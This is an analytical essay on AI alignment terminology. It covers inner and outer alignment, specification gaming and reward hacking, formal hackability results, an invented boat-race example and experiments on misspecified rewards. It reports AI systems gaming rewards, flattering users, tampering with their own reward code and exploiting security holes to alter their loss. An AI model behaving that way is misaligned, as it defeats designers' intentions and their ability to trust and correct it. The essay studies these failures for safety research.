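| Term | What it applies to | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact alignment | An agent | It takes no actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | An agent | The optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned with people |
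| Outer alignment | An objective | Every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned |
| Objective robustness | An agent | The optimal policy for its behavioural objective is acceptable by the standard of the base objective |
| Capability robustness | An agent | It performs well on its behavioural objective even in situations unlike its training |
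| Inner alignment | A mesa-optimizer | The optimal policy for its mesa-objective is acceptable by the standard of the base objective |

The references to an "optimal policy" are there to set mistakes aside. An agent is intent aligned if it would do nothing terrible were it to pursue its apparent objective without error. Hubinger then connected the terms with three implications:

- inner alignment → objective robustness
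- outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment
- intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

Outer alignment means that the base objective measures what people care about, and objective robustness means that the agent's apparent objective matches the base objective. Together they imply that the agent's apparent objective matches what people care about. Inner alignment gives objective robustness, because a mesa-optimizer whose internal objective matches the base objective should also behave in line with it. If the agent can also pursue its apparent objective competently in unfamiliar situations, it will act well.

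A second maze example, which Hubinger described on AXRP, shows what each part contributes. An agent trains on small mazes that always have a green arrow at the end, and its reward is for reaching the end. It then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It might get lost, which is a failure of capability robustness. It might navigate skilfully to the arrow, which is a failure of objective robustness. Or it might go to the end, as intended. If people wanted it to reach the end, the reward was correct in all three cases, and the agents may have behaved identically in training, so an outer aligned objective is compatible with very different results.

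The implications hold in only one direction. A model that is not an optimizer can have objective robustness without inner alignment, since it has no mesa-objective to align. A model that is both inner and outer aligned can still do harm if it is incompetent in new situations. Inner and outer alignment therefore divide up, at most, intent alignment rather than alignment as a whole, and only for mesa-optimizers.

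The new definitions also have weaknesses. The definition of intent alignment originally required an agent's behavioural objective to be "aligned with humans", and a reader asked what this meant for an objective. Hubinger changed the definition to refer to outer alignment, which he had already defined in terms of intent alignment. After a commenter pointed out that the two definitions were circular, he rewrote the definition of intent alignment in terms of optimal policies.

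A harder problem is that most of the terms rely on the behavioural objective, and one critic said it was far from clear what the "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning used to define it is. Before the pandemic, the bookings made by Alice's assistant fitted two goals equally well, so a method that looks only at behaviour would have had no basis for choosing between them. The same critic imagined an AI researcher who means well but unknowingly builds a dangerous AI, causing a catastrophe. The researcher seems to be intent aligned, so the implications between the terms require that the researcher lacks capability robustness, but the critic could not tell in what sense.

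Another reader doubted that capabilities and objectives separate so neatly in practice. They expected performance to improve smoothly with more data, computing power and model capacity, with no clear line between an agent that has the wrong objective and one that isn't capable enough yet.

### Side effects and security holes

If one objection is right, no loss function can be outer aligned at optimum. For any model M with a perfect score, there could be a model M′ that gives the same output as M for every input, but begins each run by hacking the operating system of the computer it is on. M and M′ are identical as functions from inputs to outputs, so L(M′) = L(M) = l\*. M′ also scores perfectly, but it is clearly not trying to do what people want, and one can construct such a model for any L. The objector allowed one possible exception, for a loss function that depends on something besides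 the model's output.

Hubinger replied that X and Y should include all of a model's input and output channels. Hacking the operating system is then part of the output, so M and M′ are different functions. This answers the claim that *no* loss function can qualify. But an ordinary loss function scores only the answer the model was supposed to give, so it still gives M and M′ the same score. To qualify on Hubinger's reading, a loss function would have to penalize harm through every channel a model could use, and the ones in use do not.

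One could instead consider only the system's normal output channel. Then a loss function for an image classifier could qualify as outer aligned, as long as the perfect classifier just gives the right labels. But another reader thought the term would lose its meaning if a loss function qualified only because the system had no way to do harm. Suppose the training labels for cats and dogs are swapped. If the loss function is still outer aligned, the term has little to do with what people want from the classifier. If it isn't, the original loss function presumably isn't either, because somebody could always improve its categories a little.

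Hubinger said that it would be a failure of outer alignment if a model exploited a security hole in its hardware or software to alter its own loss, because the ways a loss function can be hacked are part of its specification. He assigned the objective and the environment to outer alignment, and the architecture, inductive biases and optimization procedure to inner alignment.

We therefore cannot tell from a loss function's formula alone whether it is outer aligned. The same formula could be outer aligned on a secure computer but not on an insecure one. Almost any exploitable bug then counts as a fault in the objective, as it does under Krakovna and colleagues' broad "task specification".

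Tic-tac-toe shows how strict the resulting standard is. It is hard to think of a better reward function for the player using X than one that pays +1 if X wins, −1 if O wins and 0 otherwise. But a critic pointed out that this function fails the November 2020 definition when the game runs on a real computer, because some conceivable models would get the maximum reward by setting it to +1 directly or by repeatedly showing themselves a winning board. The critic added that this is not a problem in practice, since training current models on this reward just makes them good at tic-tac-toe. The function still fails because the definition covers every model that could achieve the optimum, including models that no actual training run would find.

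### Which data must a perfect model get right?

The November 2020 definition assumes "infinite data", and readers asked what that meant. A model can score perfectly on a finite training set by memorizing the answers, so a perfect score doesn't show what it would do with a new question. One reader suggested requiring the model to be right about every input it *could* ever encounter. Hubinger thought this was more than he needed, and harder to define. He required an optimal answer only for every input the model is ever actually given, including after deployment.

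That excludes a model that has memorized only its training data. But every model receives finitely many inputs in its lifetime, so another reader replied that a big enough table of memorized answers would still qualify, even though it doesn't seem to be trying to do anything. If such a table can never be intent aligned, then no objective is outer aligned, because some table always scores perfectly. The objection is sound given the definition's wording, because "trying" describes planners and people better than it describes tables. Still, the table is a strange thing to worry about, since it would have to contain the right answer to every question it would ever be asked, and its users would have little to complain about as long as it gave those answers.

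To apply the requirement, we also need to know what the optimal answer is. Finnveden points out in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that optimal performance depends on a data distribution as well as a loss function. This isn't a problem in chess, because a program can check who won. If people label the data, we can use what the labeller would have said about an unlabelled input.

The right output is much harder to define for a language model like GPT-3, which learned to predict text from the internet. People can give it prompts unlike anything in its training data, and there is no labeller to decide the right continuation. Defining it therefore requires a hypothetical source of further text. Finnveden considers several candidates, including the text that would exist in all the ways history could have gone, given quantum randomness, while still producing the same training data.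 He thinks this is mostly well defined but is "a bit wary" of how contrived it is.

Finnveden nevertheless thinks many prediction tasks pass the test. A model that answers every science question correctly cannot work against its users, because changing any answer would make it wrong. The exception is a prediction that affects what it predicts. If people act on a model's forecasts, the model might achieve the lowest loss by making forecasts that lead people to make the world more predictable, and a perfect forecaster of that kind could be dangerous.

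Reinforcement learning has no fixed list of questions, so Hubinger required the model to follow the optimal policy in the environment it actually experiences. One reader objected that the world keeps changing. Hubinger did not think this was a serious problem, because a description of the world's state can include whatever is changing. But he raised a worse one, that the original reward function may not be well defined over the whole world.

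A reward for reaching a door makes sense in a maze with clearly marked doors. If the agent leaves the maze, it may find a garden gate or a picture of a door, and the reward function may not determine whether either counts as a door. If it doesn't, there is no fact about which policy is optimal, and so none about whether every optimal policy is aligned. Hubinger agreed that in such cases "outer alignment starts breaking down as a concept". This concession is significant because the systems that people worry about most would act in the world at large.

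### Can a loss function have the right goal?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, doubts that it makes sense to compare loss functions with goals at all. In *Four usages of loss in AI*, Turner asks what anyone should expect to see if told that a loss function is "perfectly aligned" with the goal of writing good novels. A loss function produces signals that change the model during training, but those changes may not make the model care about good novels or about the loss itself. Turner would prefer designers to say how they want the model to think and act, and then explain why training with a given loss function would produce that.

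*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* also argues that designers do not need an objective that would be safe for a smart agent to optimize directly, and suggests that finding one may be harder than the whole alignment problem. If this is right, a project could succeed without achieving outer alignment at optimum.

One reply to *Four usages of loss in AI* defines outer alignment without goals, by whether a model that behaves badly would receive a high loss. Given enough time, training tends to correct behaviour that gets a high loss. Selecting a model for low loss in many environments also gives some reason to expect low loss in others. On this view, a loss function can be good or bad even if it contains no goal and the model doesn't want to minimize it. Outer alignment becomes a claim only about which behaviour gets rewarded, which is more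 modest than the 2020 definitions and much easier to check, at least when people can tell good behaviour from bad.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure that models don't generalize in misaligned ways. Developers can correct a model's training if someone can read a record of what it did and see what is wrong, but if its work is too complex to follow, they can't tell which behaviour to reward. The people who trained the simulated robot hand had this problem for a while, because they couldn't see whether it was touching the object. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that this had not yet become a serious problem with language models, because people could still check their work directly.

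Under the 2020 definitions, an objective based on human approval is either outer aligned or not, regardless of which system trains on it. In the 2025 account, the difficulty of outer alignment depends on how capable the system is compared with the people judging it. Human approval could therefore be an adequate objective for a weak model but a poor one for a stronger successor.

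## When and why were the two terms treated as synonyms?

"Specification gaming" and "outer alignment" did not start out as synonyms. Krakovna published her list of gaming examples in April 2018, and Hubinger and colleagues introduced "outer alignment" in June 2019. The dated sources only partly support the guess that researchers then used the terms interchangeably while their standard examples were boats and robot arms, and separated them once language models dominated the field.

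Writers have related the two terms in three ways, which the circling boat in CoastRunners can illustrate:

- Identity: specification gaming is outer misalignment, and either term describes what went wrong with the boat.
- Part and whole: stopping agents from gaming their objectives is one of several tasks that make up outer alignment.
- Symptom and cause: the boat's circling is the gaming, and the scoring rule that pays for it is the failure of outer alignment.

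The terms are synonyms only if the relation is identity.

### Gaming as outer misalignment

In October 2022, Shah and colleagues clearly treated the two terms as synonyms. They used "outer misalignment" or "specification gaming" for what results when the blueprint departs from the wishes, and "inner misalignment" or "goal misgeneralization" for what results when the behaviour departs from the blueprint. They also remarked that people often use "outer" and "inner" alignment for problems of misspecification and underspecification, so they seem to have been both recording and following a habit of the field.

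Four of the 2022 paper's seven authors (Krakovna, Kumar, Uesato and Kenton) had co-written the 2020 post that defines specification gaming as a behaviour. The paper uses the term more loosely. Its abstract describes gaming as a mechanism in which "the designer-provided specification is flawed". A later passage describes the feedback as incorrect, meaning that the optimal behaviour for the score function is undesirable. That is nearly the same as saying that the score function is not, in Hubinger's phrase, outer aligned at optimum. Read literally, this description would apply to the CoastRunners score even if no boat had ever exploited it.

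The meaning of "outer misalignment" shifted from the objective towards the behaviour, while "gaming" had shifted the other way, so the two meanings converged. For Hubinger and colleagues, the outer alignment problem is to close a gap between two objectives. In the 2022 paper, that gap *leads to* outer misalignment, so outer misalignment must be something that results from the gap, such as bad behaviour.

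Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) makes the same shift. Ngo first describes outer alignment as the problem of specifying a reward function that captures human preferences. He then describes an outer alignment *failure*, which he says is also known as reward misspecification, as a policy that behaves competently but undesirably and gets high reward. This is close to the 2020 definition of specification gaming. The wording may be partly responsible, since "outer alignment" sounds like a problem or a property, but an "outer alignment failure" sounds like an incident, which requires a system to misbehave.

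By 2024, the two terms were also treated as synonyms in neighbouring fields. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI tasked with clearing a beach of plastic bottles. When its designer adds a penalty for buying anything, the AI starts tearing half-empty bottles out of people's hands. The paper lists four terms for "this type of problem": specification gaming, reward hacking, wireheading and the outer alignment problem. It adds that completely solving the outer alignment problem would still leave the inner one. This list is about as close to synonymy as the usage gets, but at least one of the terms is narrower than the others. The paper explains that wireheading is a specific failure in which an AI gains direct control over its reward mechanism.

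More often, writers equate outer alignment with reward misspecification, which is easier to defend. *AI Safety 101*, a textbook chapter on reward misspecification, describes its subject as "also known as the Outer Alignment problem". Both terms concern how well a reward matches what people want, not how an agent behaves, so this usage stays close to the 2019 definition. It therefore doesn't make outer alignment a synonym for specification gaming, unless the writer also uses "misspecification" for the agent's behaviour, as Ngo does.

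### Gaming as a part of outer alignment

The outer alignment entry in the wiki shared by LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two forums where much of this vocabulary developed, treats specification gaming as part of outer alignment rather than a synonym for it. The entry, by markovial and colleagues, equates outer alignment with the reward misspecification problem and lists specification gaming as one of its sub-problems, next to value learning and reward shaping or modelling.

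However, the list oddly mixes different kinds of things. Specification gaming is a behaviour, value learning is a research programme for getting machines to learn what people value, and reward shaping is a technique that can itself cause specification gaming, as the boat's targets did. The list makes more sense if "specification gaming" is short for "preventing specification gaming".

The entry also builds gaming into its definition, which concerns whether the model is optimizing for the correct reward "such that there are no exploitable loopholes". A loophole is a feature of the reward, but the word "exploitable" suggests an agent exploiting it. This makes it easy to treat the sub-problem of specification gaming as the whole of outer alignment.

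Even the wiki had no single, stable definition of outer alignment for "specification gaming" to be a synonym of. An early version of the entry described outer alignment as a property of a loss function that matches the goal its designers intended, and connected it with what people usually discussed as "value alignment". A later revision equated outer alignment with reward misspecification. Another revision restricted the term to choosing a reward function, and treated choosing wisely what to train a model to do as a separate issue.

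*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) also classes specification gaming and reward hacking as outer alignment problems, and contrasts both with slower research on inner alignment. But it defines the two terms differently, with specification gaming meaning that an AI manipulates the process that generates its reward, and reward hacking meaning that it exploits loopholes in the task specification. It cites the 2020 post for the first definition, although the post's own definition of specification gaming is closer to the second. A reader who took these terms for synonyms would not notice the swap, which may be why such swaps get published.

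### Gaming as a symptom

Introductory courses have often used gaming as evidence that outer alignment is hard. The *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, whose readings include works from 2021, defines outer alignment as the difficulty of creating reward functions that specify the desired outcomes of complex tasks. It assigns the 2020 post because the post's examples of misbehaviour help "build intuitions" about that difficulty.

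*Resources*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, puts the same post first in a unit on reward misspecification. Students have to define both "reward misspecification" and "reward hacking", which suggests that BlueDot gives the terms different meanings.

*AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), describes how misspecified rewards can lead to reward hacking. Designers use proxy rewards because they are easy to measure and optimize. A proxy that fails to capture everything in the true reward is misspecified, and optimizing it may lead to reward hacking, in which an agent looks proficient by some metric but falls short by human standards. The word "may" implies that a reward can be misspecified without being hacked.

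Ji and colleagues define outer alignment in a different part of the survey, as agreement between the designers' wishes and the task specification, and credit Krakovna for the scheme. They report complaints that people understand the split between outer and inner alignment differently, and that it may divide alignment into problems that nobody needs to solve in order to succeed. They instead organize the survey around four areas of work, one of which, learning from feedback, corresponds only "approximately" to outer alignment. They therefore treat reward hacking as a failure, misspecification as its cause, and outer alignment as a goal for researchers.

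Even this careful survey is less consistent about specification gaming. According to a footnote, reward hacking can broadly count as a kind of specification gaming. The main text uses "specification gaming" both for a behaviour, in which AI systems exploit loopholes, and for a group of problems that "stem from task specification", including badly designed rewards and buggy simulators.

These dates don't support the guess that the two terms were generally synonymous until language models arrived. The sources that explicitly equate them date from 2022 and 2024, while the older curriculum treats gaming as a symptom. Two of the five main examples in the paper by Shah and colleagues also already use a language model. The guess is right only about the classic examples, which came from games and robotics. People used these examples to explain both terms, and which term they chose made little practical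 difference there.

### Why the merger was natural

The reward functions in the classic examples were short programs, so anyone who saw the Lego brick upside down could find the line that measured the height of the wrong face. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* lists such cases in a table with columns for the task, the reward function and the result. The results are things that agents did, but the caption calls them examples of "improper reward function design". Each row shows both the reward and the behaviour it led to, so it hardly seems to matter which of them the term refers to.

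Researchers also tended to judge an agent in the environment where it had trained. Suppose an agent trains until its reward is high, and its designers then watch it in the same environment, where its reward is still high. If they dislike what it does, the reward function must be giving high reward to behavior they dislike. Every competent failure is then both a case of gaming and evidence of a flawed reward function, so the two terms apply to the same cases. Ngo similarly expects a larger share of failures to be outer alignment failures when the test environment resembles the training environment.

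Simulator bugs are an exception unless one counts the simulator as part of the specification, as Krakovna and colleagues do.

The agents had no specification to game other than the reward. Nobody told the CoastRunners agent in words to win the race, for example, so "the literal specification of an objective" could only mean the reward, or at most the reward and the game together. Once a system also gets instructions, "specification" becomes ambiguous.

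In one of their paper's language-model examples, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten sample dialogues. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. The prompt also told Gopher to give the answer once it knew all the values. When the researchers then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. They classed this as goal misgeneralization and treated the sample dialogues as training data, although no reinforcement learning had taken place.

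Finally, specification gaming came to be paired with goal misgeneralization. In the 2019 scheme, outer alignment was paired with inner alignment, which concerned only mesa-optimizers. Goal misgeneralization was not limited to mesa-optimizers, and researchers could demonstrate it in ordinary agents.

In Shah and colleagues' running example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. During training, a partner bot often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, and its reward became increasingly negative, even though it could observe the penalties. The agent had only earned reward for visiting spheres in the right order, so the reward function did not cause the failure.

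The boat and the sphere agent are both competent, and both do something their designers did not want, but the boat scores high and the sphere agent scores low. Since the sphere agent illustrated inner misalignment, it was natural to use the boat to illustrate outer misalignment. "Goal misgeneralization" had become an everyday name for the inner failure, so "specification gaming" could serve as the everyday name for the outer one.

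The pairing is inexact. Goal misgeneralization is something a system does, whereas inner alignment, in the 2019 sense, is about whether two objectives match. Specification gaming and outer alignment differ in the same way. The pairing works well for teaching, but it makes the difference between a behaviour and an objective harder to see.

### Usage since 2025

The pairing is still used, sometimes with "specification gaming" in place of "outer misalignment". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names two possible sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. It says that specification gaming "occurs when the specification used to design the AI system is flawed", and sums up the two sources as an incorrect specification and an underspecified one. The 2022 paper uses the term in the same loose way, treating gaming as the flaw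 in the specification or as something that automatically comes with it.

The DeepMind paper also describes a case that involves both sources. Researchers trained AI systems in environments where they could game the reward in minor ways, such as by telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. The flawed rewards explain the flattery, but the tampering also depended on how the systems generalized from it.

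*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates outer alignment failure with "goal misspecification", which it defines as occurring when the training objective does not capture people's intentions and the AI causes harm by pursuing it. The definition combines a flawed objective with a harmful result, so it is unclear what to call a flawed objective that has not yet caused harm.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025), which shares several authors with the 2023 alignment survey, separates the terms most clearly. It discusses both under reward misspecification. The outer alignment problem is the challenge of specifying a reward that reflects human values and intentions, and reward hacking is the "behavioral outcome" when a powerful optimizer exploits a misspecified reward. The survey also returns to the student who copies homework, as an example of reward hacking. A student who has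 adopted "getting an A+" as a goal, and later cheats in the final exam, illustrates goal misgeneralization instead.

However, *AI Deception* adds that models with more awareness of their situation may tamper with feedback "even without explicit flaws", so it does not treat hacking purely as an effect of bad rewards. If so, hacking can occur without a bad objective, even though it usually indicates one.

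Other recent work disagrees about which term is broader. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, say that reward hacking is "also known as specification gaming", but then list specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking, so they use the term in two senses. The second sense excludes reward tampering and the exploitation of bugs, which have their own categories, although the 2020 post counts both as specification gaming. The remaining examples of specification gaming are the circling boat and a Tetris player that pauses the game to avoid losing.

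*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead treats specification gaming as the broader phenomenon and limits reward hacking to exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement, such as editing the program that checks the agent's work. This agrees with Ji and colleagues' footnote and contradicts the six-part list.

Shihab and colleagues' study also shows why gaming and outer alignment are different subjects in practice. Their gaming detector compares an agent's training reward with its performance on a "true objective". To define this objective for each environment, three researchers and two industry practitioners made proposals and worked towards agreement over three rounds. The detector can't be used until people have agreed on a measurable version of the intended goal. Finding such a version and getting it into the reward are part of outer alignment.

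Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the longest list of related terms in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They describe specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering, among others, as "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking. This groups specification gaming with goal misgeneralization, which the 2022 paper contrasted with it.

The paper's formal definitions are more careful than its list. Let r\*(x, y) be how good output y really is as a response to prompt x, and let r̃(x, y) be the reward used in training. Misspecification is a relation between these two functions in which r̃ fails to preserve the ranking that r\* gives. For example, suppose an honest answer has a true value of 3 and a flattering one has a true value of 1, but the training reward gives them 2 and 4. The reward is misspecified because it reverses the ranking. Reward hacking happens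 during optimization, when the model becomes more likely to produce outputs that raise r̃ while lowering r\*.

Reward tampering is a useful test of whether the terms are really interchangeable, because writers have put it in so many places:

| Work | Where it puts reward tampering |
| --- | --- |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Part of specification gaming |
| Ngo, 2022 | A category of its own, neither outer nor inner |
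| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | A special case of reward hacking |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025 | Can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization |
| Shihab and colleagues, 2025 | A kind of reward hacking, separate from specification gaming |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking |

Writers who start from gaming or hacking tend to include tampering, because the agent gets its reward without doing what people wanted. The two works in the table that start from the split between outer and inner alignment don't count it as an outer failure, since the reward function may have been fine until the agent interfered with it. Hubinger is an exception, because he counted a model that exploits a security hole to alter its own loss as a failure of outer alignment. Still, if "specification gaming" and "outer misalignment" meant the same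 thing, whether tampering counts should not depend so much on which term a writer starts from.

The two terms are still taught together. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading course from an AI alignment group at MIT, puts specification gaming in its week on outer alignment, along with reward misspecification and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because that week includes a training method, a topic's place in it does not make the topic a synonym for outer alignment. The next week's material, *Week 3*, is on inner alignment and covers both goal misgeneralization and misaligned behaviour that emerges from reward hacking. The course therefore presents hacking as both a result of flawed objectives and a source of misaligned goals.

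Treating the two terms as synonyms was natural partly because the specification a model gamed was also the reward that trained it. The newest usage includes cases where the specification and the reward differ. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" side by side, and reports specification gaming by models that had not been trained on the task in question.

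## Can an agent have a flawed reward without gaming it, or game a sound one?

An agent can have a flawed reward without gaming it, because it may never find the loophole. It can also game a sound reward by settling on a bad behaviour that scores well, even though the intended behaviour would score highest. A hypothetical boat race illustrates both cases, assuming the training reward is the only specification.

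### An invented boat race

Suppose designers want a boat to finish a race with a time limit. The setting resembles CoastRunners, but the numbers are made up. The boat can finish the course, stop halfway, or circle in a lagoon where targets keep reappearing, which uses up all its time. The training reward gives 10 points for blocks spread evenly along the course, plus a bonus B for finishing, while circling earns 60 points.

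| Behaviour | True worth to the designers | Reward if B = 5 | Reward if B = 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish the race | 1 | 15 | 65 |
| Stop halfway | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 0 | 60 | 60 |

With B = 5, the best-scoring behaviour is one that nobody wants, so the reward is not outer aligned at optimum. But a weak learner could begin with a route that stops halfway and try only small changes to it. Going a little further earns a little more, so the learner would keep extending the route until the boat crossed the finish line with 15 points. It would never come across the lagoon, so it would not game the flawed reward.

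With B = 55, only finishing earns the top score, so the reward is outer aligned at optimum. But a learner that finds the lagoon early may stay there, collecting 60 points for behaviour worth nothing to the designers, because it never tries the whole course and so never discovers the extra 5 points.

Finishing scores 10 + B and circling scores 60, so finishing is the only top-scoring behaviour if B > 50. If B is exactly 50, the two tie, and the reward still fails Hubinger's definition because it covers every top-scoring behaviour.

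The boat stuck in the lagoon can arguably count as gaming its reward even though it misses 5 points it could have earned. Krakovna excluded merely suboptimal solutions from her list, but the list includes the flipped Lego brick, a standard example of gaming that probably also earned less than the intended behaviour could have. If only top-scoring misbehaviour counted, the brick would probably have to come off the list, and gaming a reward that is outer aligned at optimum would be impossible by definition.

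A better test is to compare circling with stopping halfway. Circling earns 55 more points, but the designers would prefer half a race. If stopping halfway were not an option, circling would be the worse of the two remaining behaviours by both points and the designers' preferences, and calling it a hack would be odd.

### Hackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse and three colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

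J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two functions are unhackable on it. Usually one function is the training reward (the "proxy") and the other is the "true reward", a numerical version of the intended goal.

The boat's reward is hackable even with a finishing bonus of B = 55. Switching from stopping halfway to circling raises the reward from 5 to 60 and lowers the true worth from 0.5 to 0. A larger bonus would not help, because the boat gets it only by finishing. The designers would have to cut the reward for circling to 5 points or less.

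Skalse and colleagues wanted a condition under which increasing the proxy reward could never reduce the true reward. Unlike Hubinger's definition, theirs does not single out the optimal policy, because they chose not to assume that training finds it. Reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum, and a better search can suddenly produce very different behaviour.

That condition is easy to break by accident. In one of their examples, a robot cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it is unhackable. If only the attic is rewarded, the reward is hackable, because the robot then gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also make a reward hackable. A reward of 1 for every room is unhackable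 if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the first two rooms (worth 2.5) than for cleaning only the third (worth 3).

Whether a reward is hackable also depends on which policies are in the set. With B = 5, the boat's reward is unhackable if the set contains only finishing and stopping halfway, the only options the weak learner ever compares, but it is hackable if the set also includes circling. A proof that a reward is unhackable may therefore guarantee very little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected reward is unhackable on a set of just two policies, one that is optimal for that reward and a reference policy.

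### Every policy, or only a few?

Skalse and colleagues call a reward function *trivial* on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected return, and they call two reward functions *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order. Their main theorem covers large sets of policies, specifically any set that contains an "open" set, which roughly means some policy together with all the slightly different policies around it. On such a set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent.

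The set of all stochastic policies, which assign probabilities to actions, meets this condition. A proxy reward is therefore hackable over that set unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

Lotteries show why. Suppose the designers cut the reward for circling to 5 and keep B = 55, so that circling, stopping halfway and finishing earn 5, 5 and 65. The reward is now unhackable on those three behaviours. But suppose the boat can also draw lots before the race, finishing with probability 0.4 and circling otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 5 = 29, and its expected worth is 0.4. The lottery earns 24 points more than stopping halfway but is worth 0.1 less, so the reward is hackable again.

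To prevent this, the reward for stopping halfway must equal the expected reward of an even lottery between finishing and circling, which is (65 + 5) / 2 = 35, because the two are worth the same. If the reward were 34, a lottery with a 0.49 chance of finishing would have a higher expected reward (34.4) but be worth less than stopping halfway. If it were 36, a lottery with a 0.51 chance would have a lower expected reward (35.6) but be worth more. With rewards of 5 for circling, 35 for stopping halfway and 65 for finishing, the reward always equals 5 + 60 × true worth, so it ranks every lottery as the designers would.

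This argument works only if the boat can draw lots once and stick to the result. The theorem also covers stationary policies, which choose afresh at every step using only the current situation. In a hallway, an agent that picks left or right once and keeps going behaves very differently from one that picks again at each step. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it behaves like the averages in the lottery.

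*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem with a different, simpler geometric argument. At any policy, the proxy and the true reward each have a direction of change in which they rise fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If they are the same at every policy, the two rewards rank all policies alike.

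It does not help to consider only policies close to the best score. Go back to the original reward with B = 55, and take only boats that earn at least 64 of the possible 65 points:

- A boat that finishes 90% of the time and otherwise circles earns 64.5 points and is worth 0.9.
- A boat that finishes 98.5% of the time and otherwise stops halfway earns 64.1 points and is worth 0.9925.

The worse boat gets more reward, even though the reward is outer aligned at optimum. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that the theorem still holds for policies within any fixed margin of the optimum and for almost deterministic policies.

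By contrast, for any reward function and almost any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the original but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the original reward towards one that reverses some of its rankings. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, so at the first tie the new reward has lost a distinction between policies without reversing any. For the boat, this happens when the reward for circling rises to exactly 5, the same as for stopping halfway.

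*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* fixes a small gap in the original version of this result by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The action frequencies of two policies always lie on a line, for example, and any reward that distinguishes between the two policies either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses that ranking. The correction does not change the main theorem.

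The theorem implies that if the true reward covers everything people care about, a reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes will almost certainly rank some pair of policies the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues infer that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions because their definition is so strict. The misranked pair might include a robot that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, and training on dishes is very unlikely to produce that robot. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", so experiments are needed to find out how often hacking happens.

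### What happened when agents became more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on this question. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them and measured the true reward, which the agents never received. Each proxy gave the right considerations the wrong weights, measured a concept in the wrong way (such as average speed in place of commuting time), or covered only part of the area that mattered.

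| Task | True reward | Proxies | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling some of the cars on a road | Short commutes, little acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting COVID-19 restrictions | Low economic, health and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Playing the Atari game Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Low expected cost of treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

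Pan and colleagues made agents more capable mainly by using larger neural networks, increasing the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. In some tasks they also trained for longer, allowed more precise actions or supplied better observations. They describe all four changes as ways to enlarge the set of policies that an agent can effectively search. In the boat race, a similar change could let the weak learner find the lagoon.

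More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it dropped sharply at a certain model size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. The average speed rose because the cars already on the highway were more numerous and no longer had to slow down, but the people on the ramp were stuck, so the average commute became much longer.

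The smaller networks had the same flawed reward and did roughly what people wanted, like the weak learner with B = 5. Pan and colleagues chose a network with a single hidden layer of four units as the trustworthy reference for the version of the merging task that rewarded average speed.

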